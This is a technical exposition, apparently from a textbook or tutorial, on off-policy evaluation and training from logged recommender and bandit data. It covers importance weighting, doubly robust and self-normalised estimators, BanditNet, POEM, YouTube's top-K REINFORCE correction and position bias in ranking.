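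Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, reduce large weights gradually by choosing new weights that minimise a bound on the error. If the bound assumes nothing about the reward model's accuracy, a weight w becomes min(w, λ), which is ordinary clipping applied to the doubly robust correction. If the bound takes that accuracy into account, w becomes λw / (w² + λ). With λ = 100, a weight of 1.11 barely changes, a weight of 10 becomes 5, and a weight of 100 becomes about 1. The corrections from the most extreme records almost disappear, so for those records the estimate relies mainly on the reward model's prediction.

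They compared the two rules in 108 conditions, built from nine datasets, six logging policies and two kinds of reward. With no reward model, gradual shrinkage was significantly better in 51 conditions and clipping in 21. With a trained reward model, clipping was better in 49 to 58 conditions and gradual shrinkage in 28 to 30. These counts use the best λ in hindsight, which an analyst wouldn't know in practice. They recommend trying both rules and choosing by estimated bias and variance. They advise against the version that did best with deterministic rewards because it did much worse with noisy ones.

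### Thousands of similar actions

When a system has thousands of possible actions, most appear in the log too rarely for any of these methods to work well. Many actions differ little in what matters to the user, and an estimator can use this similarity. In Bing's advertising system, many different internal scores led to the same set of advertisements on the page. Users never saw the scores, so Bottou and colleagues weighted the data by the probability of the displayed set rather than the probability of the scores. This widened the range of changes they could evaluate accurately from the same data.

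Saito and Joachims generalise the idea with embeddings, which are descriptions of an action such as a film's genre or a product's category. Their estimator, marginalized IPS, uses the weight

w(x, e) = (probability that the target policy produces description e) / (probability that the logging policy does)

In their small example, the logging policy never takes one of three actions, which the target policy takes 20% of the time, so ordinary IPS lacks support for that action. But the other two actions sometimes share its descriptions, so every description has support, and the largest importance weight falls from 4 to 1.5.

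The method assumes that an action affects the reward only through its description. Suppose two replies belong to the same category, but one succeeds 80% of the time and the other 40%. The old model used them equally often, and the new one would use only the better reply. Both models produce the category equally often, so the weight is 1 and the estimate is 60%, although the true value is 80%. More detailed descriptions reduce this bias, but if every action has a unique description, the method becomes ordinary IPS and is just as noisy.

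In the simulations with 10,000 records, the mean squared error of IPS was 1.38 times that of the new method when there were 10 actions and 12.38 times when there were 5,000. When descriptions had 20 features, error was lowest with four of them left out. This broke the assumption slightly, but the fall in variance outweighed the added bias.

Saito and Joachims also tested the method on 100,000 records from ZOZOTOWN. When features were selected automatically, it was more accurate than IPS in about 80% of resampled logs. Without selection it did about as well as IPS, so the choice of description mattered more than the new formula. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes the descriptions from the intermediate outputs of a trained reward model, so they don't have to be written by hand. In its experiments, these descriptions worked better than predefined ones on both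 synthetic and real data.

### Estimating the difference between two policies

A team deciding whether to replace a model mainly needs to know how much better the new one is. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, estimate this difference directly from one log:

V_Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ [(π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) − π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)) / pᵢ] rᵢ

Records on which the two policies agree contribute nothing to the estimated difference between them, so they add no noise. In general, the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. Comparing the policies on the same records therefore helps when chance variation in those records moves both estimates in the same direction.

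Suppose the support team wants to give long answers to 20% of easy questions instead of 10%, and change nothing else. The value would rise from .600 to .605. The estimates of these two values have standard errors of .015 and .017. If their errors were unrelated, the difference would have a standard error of .023, far too large to detect a rise of .005. Estimating the difference directly gives a standard error of .007. Subtracting the best constant baseline from the rewards, as Jeunen and Ustimenko also propose, reduces this to about .0023.

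The benefit disappears when the two policies never choose the same action. This is the case for always answering at length and always answering briefly, so their estimated difference of .10 has a standard error of .082, larger than that of either policy's estimated value. Using a baseline reduces the standard error to .052.

In one of the paper's simulations, the true difference was also .005. The direct estimates could detect it, but separate estimates didn't at any sample size tested. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because it counted separate estimates as different only if their confidence intervals didn't overlap, which is stricter than necessary.

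The paper also reports two 14-day live tests of policies trained with these estimates on a short-video platform. The policy trained on the ordinary estimate raised the target metric by 0.04% to 0.27%, and the one trained on the difference raised it by 0.14% to 0.32%. Neither had a detectable effect on user retention. Because the intervals overlap and the tests were separate, the results don't show that one training method is better.

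Bottou and colleagues had proposed a related estimator that replaces the constant baseline with a prediction based only on things that neither policy can affect, such as the time of day. At Bing, clicks varied far more from hour to hour than between the systems they compared.

### Choosing an estimator and judging its output

The team should first check that the mean weight is close to 1. In the example its standard error is .067, so a mean outside roughly .87 to 1.13 would be a warning. The effective sample size then shows whether a few records dominate the estimate. If it is tiny, the team can evaluate a policy closer to the old one or collect data with more exploration.

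When there are few actions and their propensities were recorded, the doubly robust estimator is a good default, and a constant baseline is a good alternative if a reward model would be hard to fit. Wang and colleagues fit the reward model on one half of the log, evaluate on the other, then swap the halves and average, so the reward model is never evaluated on records it was fitted to. When there are thousands of actions, descriptions of them are worth trying if people who know the product believe the descriptions capture what users respond to.

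It also helps to compute several estimates and compare them. In the example, the direct method and the doubly robust estimator differ by .20, about five standard errors. Such a gap means the reward model or the propensities are wrong. Comparing predictions with outcomes separately for easy and hard questions would reveal the cause.

If an estimate uses clipping, the analyst should repeat it with several caps. The table gives the range that Bottou and colleagues' argument implies for each policy. The lower end is the clipped estimate.

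| Cap | Mean weight | Always long | Always short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | .65 | .55 |
| 8 | .90 | .56 to .66 | .52 to .62 |
| 5 | .75 | .425 to .675 | .475 to .725 |
| 2 | .60 | .29 to .69 | .43 to .83 |

The ranking of the two policies by their clipped estimates reverses at a cap of about 6.7. Because the ranking depends on the cap, it is not evidence for either policy.

The IPS estimate of the advantage of long answers is .10, which happens to be exactly right, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −.06 to .26, so 1,000 records are too few to show whether long answers are better. A doubly robust estimate with a reward model that includes question type has a standard error of about .04. Its interval runs from .02 to .18, which is just above zero and so favours long answers.

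Such intervals can fail badly when weights are very large. If the old model took an action one time in a thousand, a log of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of not containing it. For a policy that always takes this action, IPS would then give an estimate of zero with a standard error of zero. The mean weight would also be zero, which is another reason to always report it.

The best way to check an estimation method is to compare its estimates with the results of a past A/B test, provided the log from that period has propensities. Bottou and colleagues randomly varied the score an advertisement needed to appear above Bing's search results, and recorded 22 million result pages over five weeks. They used these pages to estimate the effect of lowering the required scores by about 18%. A second, equally large group of pages used the lower scores, and its measured results closely matched the estimates.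 The randomisation caused no significant change in clicks or revenue per page. The inner intervals widened sharply for changes outside the range the experiment had explored.

One match could be luck, so a team should compare estimates with several past tests and note the typical error. With errors of about 11%, as on ZOZOTOWN's logs, a team could still tell that one policy earned 40% more clicks than another, but it could not reliably detect a 2% improvement. The Bing test randomized individual page views rather than users, so it measured how people respond to a changed page but not how their habits might change after weeks of using the new system.

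## Training a new policy from the log

Training searches a huge number of possible policies for the one with the best estimated score. This makes estimation errors more dangerous than when scoring a single existing policy, because an estimator that is right on average can still score a bad policy far too high and lead the search to it.

### Four objectives

The table compares four ways to train on a log. The middle columns show what one record contributes, where π is short for π(a | x), r̂ is a reward model's prediction, and w is the importance weight π/p. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the direction of change in a model's parameters that increases the quantity fastest.

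| Method | Quantity to maximise | Gradient | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on successes | r log π | r ∇log π | Keeps most of the old model's habits |
| Fit a reward model and act on it | −(r − r̂)² | 2(r − r̂) ∇r̂ | Picks actions whose reward it overestimates |
| Maximise the IPS estimate | w r | w r ∇log π | Picks policies whose value it overestimates |
| Maximise IPS with a penalty | w r, minus a penalty for leaving the logging policy | w r ∇log π, minus the penalty's gradient | Can stay too close to the old model |

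*Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems* (Liang and Vlassis, 2022) shows that, with enough data and a flexible model, fine-tuning on successes produces a policy whose probabilities are proportional to π₀(a | x) q(x, a), the old probability times the average reward. On the support assistant's easy questions, long answers succeed 90% of the time and short ones 80%, so the odds of a long answer rise by a factor of only 1.125, from 1:9 to 1:8. A team could deploy the new policy, collect a fresh log and fine-tune again, but it would take 19 rounds for long answers to become more common than short ones. Each round improves the policy because, up to a constant, the objective is a lower bound on the new policy's value and equals the true value at the old policy.

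A reward model predicts the reward of every action, and the system takes the action with the highest prediction, so it can switch to the better action at once. If the model uses question type, it will usually correctly predict higher rewards for long answers on both types of question. But the log has only 50 examples of the rarer answer for each type, and chance would make short answers to hard questions look better in about one log in 14. If the model ignores question type, it will predict the naive averages, and the system will always answer briefly, which is worse than keeping the old policy.

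### The importance-weighted gradient

The third method changes the policy directly. In the formula for its value, only π depends on the parameters:

∇V(π) = Σₓ Pr(x) Σₐ ∇π(a | x) q(x, a)

By the chain rule, ∇π = π ∇log π. Multiplying and dividing by π₀ then gives

∇V(π) = Σₓ Pr(x) Σₐ π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × q(x, a) × ∇log π(a | x)

This is an average over actions that the logging policy chose, so the log can estimate it:

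∇V(π) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ ∇log π(aᵢ | xᵢ)

The numerator of each weight changes as training changes the policy, while the propensity stays at its logged value. If training starts from the logging policy, every weight is 1 at first, so the first update is the same as in fine-tuning on successes. Later updates differ because the weights change with the policy.

Suppose the support assistant has one adjustable parameter for easy questions, the log-odds of a long answer. Let ℓ be the current probability of a long answer. The average update per easy question is .09 − .81ℓ for fine-tuning on successes and .10 × ℓ(1 − ℓ) for the weighted gradient. Both equal .009 at ℓ = .10, where training starts. The fine-tuning update falls to zero at ℓ = .11, so training stops there. The weighted gradient stays positive until ℓ reaches 1, because its factor of .10 is the true difference between the two success rates.

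### When a policy acts several times

A support conversation may have several turns, and each answer affects what the user says next. The context x_t at turn t is the conversation so far. The probability of a whole conversation is a product of the policy's choices and the user's responses. The user's part is the same under either policy, so it cancels from the importance weight and leaves a product of ratios:

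W_T = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T

Small differences between policies compound over a conversation. If the old policy gives two answers equal probability at each turn and the new one gives them probabilities of .6 and .4, the average squared weight is 1.04 for one turn, 1.48 for ten and about 50 for a hundred. A thousand conversations of a hundred turns would carry about as much information as 20 from the new policy.

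Per-decision weighting removes some of this noise. An action cannot affect a reward that came before it, so the reward at turn t needs only the ratios up to that turn:

V ≈ (1/n) Σ (W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + … + W_T r_T)

The sum outside the brackets runs over conversations. A thumbs-up on the first turn is now multiplied by only one ratio, however long the conversation lasts. But per-decision weighting doesn't help if the only reward comes at the end, such as a reward for solving the problem.

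The exact gradient multiplies ∇log π(a_t | x_t) by the sum of W_k r_k over the current and all later turns k. A common approximation keeps only the current ratio:

w_t ∇log π(a_t | x_t) × (r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T)

Liang and Vlassis describe earlier work on YouTube recommendations as a one-step correction of this kind, with clipped weights. The correction avoids the product of ratios but leaves out two effects of changing the policy.

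Without the earlier ratios, training doesn't account for changes in which situations the policy will encounter. Suppose the old assistant asks a clarifying question in 10% of conversations, and the new one always will. All of the new assistant's later replies will then follow a clarifying question, but such replies still count for only a tenth of the training signal. This matters little if the model can learn each situation separately. A small model that has to compromise between situations may do worst in the one it will encounter most.

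Without the later ratios, an action gets credit for what the old policy did next. Suppose the old assistant follows a clarifying question with a tailored answer 10% of the time and a generic answer otherwise. Tailored answers succeed 90% of the time and generic ones 50%, so clarifying succeeds 54% of the time in the log. If answering immediately succeeds 60% of the time, the approximation will discourage clarifying, even though a model that had learned to tailor its answers would succeed 90% of the time after clarifying. Both errors are small while the new policy is close to the old one. They also matter within a single answer if each token counts as a step.

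### Why training finds overestimated policies

Suppose a team compares 100 policies that all have a true value of .60, and each estimate has an independent standard error of .066. The highest estimate will be about .77 on average, so the policy with the highest estimate will almost certainly perform worse than estimated. If 50 of the policies resemble the old one and their estimates have a standard error of only .015, the highest estimate will almost certainly belong to one of the other 50. Choosing the highest estimate therefore favours policies that the log contains little data on, since their estimates vary most.

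Swaminathan and Joachims call their answer counterfactual risk minimisation. Instead of the estimate alone, it maximises

V̂(π) − λ √(Var(u) / n)

Here u is a record's reward times its clipped weight, V̂ is the average of u, and the square root is the estimate's standard error. The setting λ controls how cautious the search is. The objective comes from a theorem that holds for all policies in the search at once. With high probability, each policy's true value is at least its clipped estimate minus both a multiple of the standard error and a smaller term that shrinks as the log grows. Maximising the objective is therefore a way to find the policy with the highest guaranteed value.

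In the support example with λ = 1 and no clipping, always answering at length scores .65 − .066 = .584, and keeping the old policy scores .60 − .015 = .585. A policy that answers all hard questions and about a third of the easy ones at length scores highest, at .593, and its true value is about .62. With 10,000 records, the standard errors are less than a third as large, so the penalty no longer outweighs the gain from always answering at length, which then scores highest.

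POEM (Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models) applies this objective to policies that give each action a linear score and turn the scores into probabilities. Swaminathan and Joachims tested it on four datasets in which an item can have several labels. They trained a weak model on 5% of the labelled data, sampled predictions from it, and recorded how many labels were wrong but not which ones. The table shows the average number of wrong labels per item on new data.

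| Dataset | Possible labels | Logging policy | IPS | POEM | Full labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 6 | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 | .659 |
| Yeast | 14 | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 | 2.822 |
| TMC | 22 | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 | 1.189 |
| LYRL | 4 | 1.463 | .921 | .918 | .222 |

POEM beat plain IPS on every dataset, although the gap on LYRL was tiny. On TMC, which has the most possible label combinations, the penalty nearly doubled the improvement over the logging policy. The penalty also made the result depend less on the optimiser. On Scene, with a different optimiser, IPS reached 1.519, barely better than the logging policy, while POEM reached 1.143.

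The penalty can't replace exploration. When Swaminathan and Joachims made the logging policy more and more deterministic, POEM's advantage shrank until POEM only matched a version of the old policy that always took its top choice.

### Propensity overfitting

Suppose a system chooses uniformly at random among ten actions, every reward is 1, and no context occurs twice. Every policy then has a value of 1. But a flexible model can memorise the log and choose the logged action in each context. Its importance weights are then all 1 / 0.1 = 10, so its IPS estimate is 10, ten times its true value.

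Swaminathan and Joachims call this propensity overfitting in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. The proof that IPS is unbiased assumes that the policy doesn't depend on the log, but this policy was built to match the log's random draws. On new records, the policy would match about one action in ten, and the estimate would return to about 1. The overfitting also shows in the average weight, which is 10 on the training log but should be about 1.

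Copying the logged actions does no harm in this example because all the actions are equally good, but it would if, say, a failure counted as 1 and a success as 2. Repeating a logged failure then adds 10 to the sum and avoiding it adds nothing, so training makes the model more likely to repeat failures. If a failure counts as −1 and a success as 0, the model can reach the highest possible score by avoiding every logged action, including the successful ones. Adding a constant to all rewards shouldn't change which policy training selects, but with IPS on a finite log it can.

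The effect was large on TMC. When Swaminathan and Joachims coded the outcomes so that a policy could score better by avoiding the logged actions, POEM's average weight fell to .000 and it got 17.3 of the 22 labels wrong, which is worse than random guessing. With the opposite coding, the average weight was 2.8 and POEM got 2.15 labels wrong. The variance penalty couldn't prevent the first result because a policy that avoids every logged action has an estimated variance of zero.

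#### Self-normalisation

Self-normalised IPS divides by the sum of the weights, so the copying policy scores 10 / 10 = 1, the correct value. Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to every policy's score, so the ranking doesn't change. With this estimator in place of IPS, POEM got about 2.07 labels wrong on TMC under either coding, and its average weight was about .94. This version also made fewer errors than ordinary POEM on the other three datasets.

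Self-normalisation keeps the estimate within the range of the rewards, but a model can still score 1 by repeating the logged successes and avoiding the logged failures. The variance penalty is therefore still useful. Without it, the self-normalised method got 3.61 labels wrong on average on TMC, slightly more than the logging policy.

#### BanditNet's reward shift

Large neural networks learn from small batches of records, and self-normalisation doesn't suit this. Its denominator depends on the whole log, so averaging the gradients of small batches doesn't give the right gradient. Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018), in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, solved this with a method called BanditNet. If the best policy's average weight were known, one could maximise ordinary IPS while holding the average weight at that value. The standard way to handle such a constraint, a Lagrange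 multiplier λ, turns the objective into

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ − λ)

BanditNet uses IPS but subtracts a constant from every reward, and this works with small batches. The right constant is unknown, so BanditNet trains a network for each of several values and keeps the network with the best self-normalised estimate. In the example where every reward is 1, subtracting 1 makes every reward 0, so copying the log no longer raises the IPS estimate.

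Joachims and colleagues tested BanditNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a logging policy that was wrong about 49% of the time. The trained network's error rate fell from 13% to 8.2% as the log grew, and with enough feedback it matched a network trained on full labels. They counted a wrong answer as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, and found that shifting the losses down by .8 to 1.0 worked well. Subtracting .9, for example, makes the loss −.9 for a right answer and .1 for a wrong one, so training mostly reinforces right answers and only mildly discourages wrong ones. With no shift, the network ended up worse than the logging policy.

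They also suggest discarding any trained network whose average importance weight is too far from 1. In their experiment, the acceptable range was 0.974 to 1.026.

#### A baseline that needs no search

Gupta and colleagues calculate the constant instead of searching for it. They show that BanditNet, a constant baseline β, and a doubly robust estimator with a constant reward model all have the same gradient when the constant is the same. The choice of constant then matters more than the choice of method, and they choose the one that makes the gradient least noisy:

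β* = Σᵢ (‖∇π(aᵢ | xᵢ)‖² / pᵢ²) rᵢ / Σᵢ (‖∇π(aᵢ | xᵢ)‖² / pᵢ²)

β* is an average reward, weighted toward the records that most affect the update. When every reward is 1, β* is 1, and subtracting it removes the incentive to copy the log. On the support assistant's easy questions, β* is 0.89, and subtracting it cuts the variance of the gradient to about a ninth.

Joachims and colleagues rejected the standard variance-minimising baseline because computing it seemed to need new samples from the policy in training. They also doubted that gradient noise was the main problem. Gupta and colleagues point out that their formula for this baseline averages over the logging policy's actions, which the log already contains. In their simulated recommendation tasks, their method had less gradient noise than BanditNet and reached a considerably higher value. It learned faster than self-normalisation on the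 full log but ended at a similar value, so its advantage is clearest when training in small batches.

Evaluation has its own best baseline, given in the previous section. Jeunen and Gupta (2026) prove in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that, on a large log, this baseline gives estimates at least as accurate as those from self-normalisation. Self-normalisation behaves like a baseline fixed at the policy's own value. For the policy of always answering at length, that value is .65, while the best baseline is .89. They still consider self-normalisation a convenient default for very small logs.

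### Penalties for leaving the logging policy

The variance penalty keeps a policy near the old one indirectly, because distant policies have noisier estimates. A more direct method subtracts a multiple β of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. (This β is unrelated to the baseline.) Liang and Vlassis show that the best policy under this penalty is

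π(a | x) ∝ π₀(a | x) exp(q(x, a) / β)

On easy questions, training with a KL penalty of β = .1 raises the share of long answers from 10% to 23%, and β = .02 raises it to 94%. The KL penalty becomes infinite for an action the old policy never takes, so it rules such actions out. The variance penalty doesn't penalize them, because they add nothing to the estimate or to its standard error. But the KL penalty doesn't relax by itself as the log grows, so the team has to decide how far the policy can move given the data.

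Liang and Vlassis turn the formula into a training method that uses no importance weights and instead weights each record's log π by exp(r/β). When each reward is a single success or failure, the method averages exp(r/β) over individual outcomes instead of applying the exponential to the average reward. However small β is, the odds of a long answer to an easy question then rise by at most a factor of 1.125, the same as for fine-tuning on successes. To get the larger changes that the formula gives, the team needs a reward model to supply q.

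Small policy updates suit systems that are retrained often, and Liang and Vlassis argue that most commercial recommenders are. They found that importance-weighted training tended to move the new policy too far from the logging policy, with no easy way to control the distance.

A penalty can also be designed to provide a guarantee. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, maximises a lower confidence bound on a ranking policy's value, so that the new ranking is very likely to be at least as good as the deployed one. The guarantee depends on a model of how users click and fails if they behave differently. The thesis therefore adds a second method whose guarantee doesn't depend on any assumption about user behaviour.

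### Whether training needs the weights

Yuan also tested importance weights in the experiments with simulated feedback described earlier. These experiments used two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, as "decision heads", which assign a probability to each option on a list without writing any text.

Yuan's method is a form of reward modelling. It treats the probability p_a that the model gives the chosen option as a forecast of success, and minimises (r − p_a)². This is a proper score, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability of success. Training on a success raises the chosen option's probability, while training on a failure lowers it and shifts probability to the other options.

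With the smaller model, the new method led fine-tuning on successes by 2.6 points on Banking77, the set of bank messages, after 5,000 interactions. The 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.3 points accounts for the choice of test messages but not for variation between training runs. Yuan ran the new method three times, and its lead ranged from 2.4 to 3.0 points. After 500 interactions the two methods were level. With the larger model, the lead was 3.4 points.

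Training on failures also made the model confident less often, but more accurate when it was. Yuan's model had at least 95% confidence in its answers to 74% of messages, and 98.6% of those answers were right. The successes-only model was this confident on 92% of messages, with 94.2% of those answers right.

The score works as a loss but not as a reward for a policy gradient, because training can then favour a wrong option over a right one. A wrong option with a probability of .05 gets a reward of 1 − .05² = .9975, because the low probability is an excellent forecast of failure. A right option with a probability of .60 gets only 1 − .40² = .84. In one run with this reward, accuracy on questions about the sentiment of film reviews fell from 63.6% to 11.1%.

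Importance weights made no measurable difference to accuracy. Yuan weighted the squared errors by 1/p, using a policy-gradient method that has the same average update, and accuracy changed by −0.1 points (interval −0.6 to +0.3). Weighting the successes-only method changed its accuracy by 0.0 points (−0.3 to +0.4). Clipping can't explain the first result, since it affected fewer than 1% of those weights. Yuan didn't test POEM, BanditNet or a doubly robust method, so the experiment shows only that weights didn't help this kind of regression.

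This result is expected in theory for a well-specified model, one that can represent the true success probabilities. For any context and action, the expected squared error is lowest when the forecast equals the true success rate. If the logging policy rarely took that action, there is less data for estimating the rate, but the best forecast is the same. Weights affect only how the model trades errors on one action against errors on another, and a model that can fit every action doesn't need to make that trade.

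The argument fails if the reward model can't represent the true rewards. The reward model that ignores question type predicts .75 for short answers and .45 for long ones. Weighting each record by 1/p changes the predictions to .55 and .65, so the system correctly chooses long answers.

Yuan's own method would run into a similar problem with the support assistant. Its option probabilities must sum to 1, which fits Banking77 because exactly one option is right. But on easy questions, long answers succeed 90% of the time and short answers 80%, so the success rates sum to 1.7. Without weights, the best fit gives long answers a probability of .27 on easy questions and .43 on hard ones, so the system would always answer briefly and score .55. With weights of 1/p, that probability is .55 on both, so the system would always answer at length and score .65. A model with a separate success probability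 for each answer could represent the true rates and wouldn't need the weights.

Noisy feedback also makes the model misspecified, because flipping outcomes at random changes what the success rates sum to. Yuan flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of outcomes, and accuracy fell by 0.6, 2.2 and 4.1 points. These figures depend on stopping training early, when the model best predicted held-out logged outcomes. When training continued to the end with 30% flipped, the model memorised the noise and its accuracy fell to 73.4%, below the 85.1% it had before training on the log.

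Even when weights are needed, they may not work in a large network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights had a strong effect early on, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of images classified as dogs. A language model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases behaved similarly. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, there is no longer a trade-off between examples, so the weights have little effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theoretical account of these results.

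Penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored some of the weights' influence, but the amount depended on the strength of the penalty, so it is hard to know how much the weights are correcting the model. The weights' fading influence doesn't explain Yuan's result, because that training stopped after one to four passes, well before convergence. A team that isn't sure whether its model is well specified can train it with and without weights, then use a doubly robust estimate to compare the two policies on records that weren't used to train either one.

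## Off-policy correction in recommender systems

YouTube trained part of its recommender with importance weights and tested each piece of the method on live users. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes the model, which chooses among millions of videos. It is one of several candidate generators, models that each nominate videos from the whole catalogue. A separate ranking model then decides which nominations appear on the homepage or beside the video someone is watching.

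A recurrent neural network processes a user's history one event at a time and turns it into a vector. The policy compares this vector with one for each video and gives better matches a higher probability. The reward reflects various kinds of user activity, added up over 4 to 10 hours, and is zero for a recommendation that nobody clicks.

Chen and colleagues trained the recommender with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, which makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. REINFORCE assumes that the current policy chose the actions in its data. This was not true at YouTube, because logs arrived every few hours, training updated the model many times before a new version went live, and some of the data came from other recommenders that chose very differently. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each record's gradient by an importance weight, keeping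 only the ratio for the current action.

### Estimating the logging policy

"Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System" estimates propensities, the probabilities with which the logged videos were chosen. They couldn't be recorded, because many of the recommenders that produced the logs were outside the team's control and some were deterministic. The estimate comes from a second output added to the main policy's network, which uses the same user vector to predict how likely the whole mix of recommenders was to choose each video. This output learns from every logged recommendation, while the main policy learns only from those that earned a reward. Training the second output doesn't change the user vector, so it can't interfere with the main policy. Using a separate network for the estimate took more computation and brought no improvement.

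Combining the logs of several deterministic systems can make their choices look random, as combining different days did in Strehl and colleagues' method. This works only if the user vector contains whatever the other recommenders based their choices on. Otherwise, the weights are wrong in the same way as when the support assistant's log omitted question type.

The estimates for rarely shown videos are tiny and unreliable, so Chen and colleagues capped the weights at e³, or about 20.

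The first test of the correction was a simulation with ten items, numbered 1 to 10, each with a reward equal to its number. The logging policy favours the worst items and chooses item 1 ten times as often as item 10. Without weights, training converges to probabilities proportional to the logging probability times the reward. Items 1 and 10 both end up with a probability of 4.5%, because item 10 earns ten times the reward but is logged a tenth as often. The average reward rises from 4.0 under the logging policy to 5.5. With weights, training converges to always choosing item 10, for a reward of 10.

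### From one video to a whole page

The standard correction looks for the single best video, but YouTube recommends many at once. The number of possible pages is far too large to learn about each one separately. Chen and colleagues simplify the problem by treating a page as K independent draws from the policy, with duplicates removed. The probability that a video appears on the page is then

α = 1 − (1 − π)^K

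They also assume that a user interacts with at most one video on the page, and that a video's expected reward doesn't depend on what appears beside it. The second assumption would fail for two nearly identical videos, since few people want to watch both.

Putting α in place of π in the weighted gradient gives (α / p) R ∇log α, where R is the reward and p the estimated propensity. By the chain rule, ∇log α = (1/α) (dα/dπ) ∇π, and ∇π = π ∇log π. The two factors of α cancel, which leaves

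(π / p) × K(1 − π)^(K−1) × R ∇log π

This is the standard weighted gradient multiplied by K(1 − π)^(K−1). The multiplier is the rate at which a video's chance of reaching the page increases with π. The table lists its value for K = 16, the setting YouTube used.

| Probability per draw (π) | Chance of appearing on the page (α) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| .001 | 1.6% | 15.8 |
| .01 | 14.9% | 13.8 |
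| .1 | 81% | 3.3 |
| .17 | 95% | 1.0 |
| .5 | over 99.99% | .0005 |

A rare video that receives a reward gets an update almost 16 times as large as under the standard correction. A video with a probability of .5 gets about a two-thousandth of the standard update, because it is already almost certain to be on the page. Training then stops raising its probability, which leaves room for other good videos.

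A second simulation had ten items and a page with room for two. The best item had a reward of 10, the next 9, and the rest 1 each. The logging policy chose items uniformly at random. The standard correction put nearly all the probability on the best item, so the policy hardly distinguished the second-best from the poor ones. The top-K correction gave the second-best item a large share as well. Calculation shows that its objective is highest when the two good items have probabilities of 53% and 47%.

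### What the live tests found

Each row of the table is a separate A/B test on YouTube. A dash means that Chen and colleagues give no figure.

| Change | Control | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample recommendations at random, same training | Always recommend the most probable videos | No significant change | – |
| Sample at random and train on the resulting data | No sampling, same amount of training data | +0.07% | – |
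| Standard correction | Weight records by reward only | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction, K = 16 | Standard correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Raise the cap from about 20 to about 148 | Top-K correction with the cap at about 20 | −0.52% | – |

The gains can't be added up because each successful change became part of the production system, which then served as the control for the next test and supplied its training data. For example, moving from the standard correction, which is the same as K = 1, to K = 16 raised viewing time by 0.85%. Once K = 16 was in production, going back to K = 1 lowered it by only 0.66%. In the same series, K = 2 lowered viewing time by 0.35%, and K = 32 did about as well as K = 16. A follow-up test found a gain of 0.15% for K = 8.

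The evidence for the standard correction alone is mixed. People viewed more videos, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that they enjoyed the site more. But if total viewing time really stayed the same, people spent about half a percent less time on each video, which could also mean that they gave up on more of them. The top-K result is clearer because viewing time was the main measure throughout.

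Chen and colleagues suggest that the looser cap did harm through something like propensity overfitting. Once the cap was in place, self-normalised weights and a penalty for diverging from the logging policy brought no further gain. Liang and Vlassis favour small updates, but Chen and colleagues argue that catalogues and tastes change so fast that the policy has to change substantially. A cap allows such changes while limiting how much any single record can contribute.

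Tests like these may also understate how well a new model would perform. In the tests of the correction, only a small share of users got the new model, so nearly all its training data came from the control model's recommendations. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) reports from experience at the games platform Roblox that this arrangement often favours the model already in production. A new model might do better once it had replaced that model and could learn from its own recommendations.

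### Results that nobody looked at

A user may not click a video because it was unappealing or because they never scrolled down to it. The system's propensities don't distinguish these cases, since they give only the probability that the system chose the video. This problem is called position bias, and it is best understood in search engines, where people look at the top results far more often than at lower ones.

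*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) weights each click by the inverse of the probability that the user examined the result. In its simplest model, people click on a result if they examine it and find it relevant, and the chance of examining it, p_r, depends only on its rank r, so each click at rank r counts 1/p_r times. Suppose 1,000 people are each shown a page where the results at ranks 1 and 10 are both relevant to 300 of them. Everyone examines the first result, but only 12% examine the tenth. The log will contain 300 clicks on the first and 36 on the tenth, and weighting each of those 36 clicks by 1/0.12 brings the tenth result's total to 300 as well.

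To score a new ranking, they add up the positions it gives to the relevant results, so a lower total is better. The estimate from the log is

(1/n) Σ (new rank of the clicked result) / (p_r at its old rank)

where the sum runs over clicks and n is the number of searches. A relevant result gets a click with probability p_r, so on average it contributes p_r × (new rank / p_r), which is its new rank. An irrelevant result contributes nothing in either case. The method therefore needs no propensities for unclicked results, and nobody has to guess why a result got no click. The search engine can even be deterministic, because the randomness comes from the users.

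If people sometimes click on irrelevant results, the estimate is biased, but the better ranking still gets the better score on average. This holds as long as people who examine a result are more likely to click if it is relevant, and the rate of mistaken clicks doesn't depend on rank. It can fail if people trust the top results and click on them regardless of their content.

The search engine can estimate the examination probabilities with a small experiment. For some searches, it swaps the top result with one further down. The same result then appears at different ranks, so the ratio of its click rates at those ranks estimates the ratio of their examination probabilities. The ratios are enough because multiplying all the probabilities by a constant doesn't change which ranking scores best.

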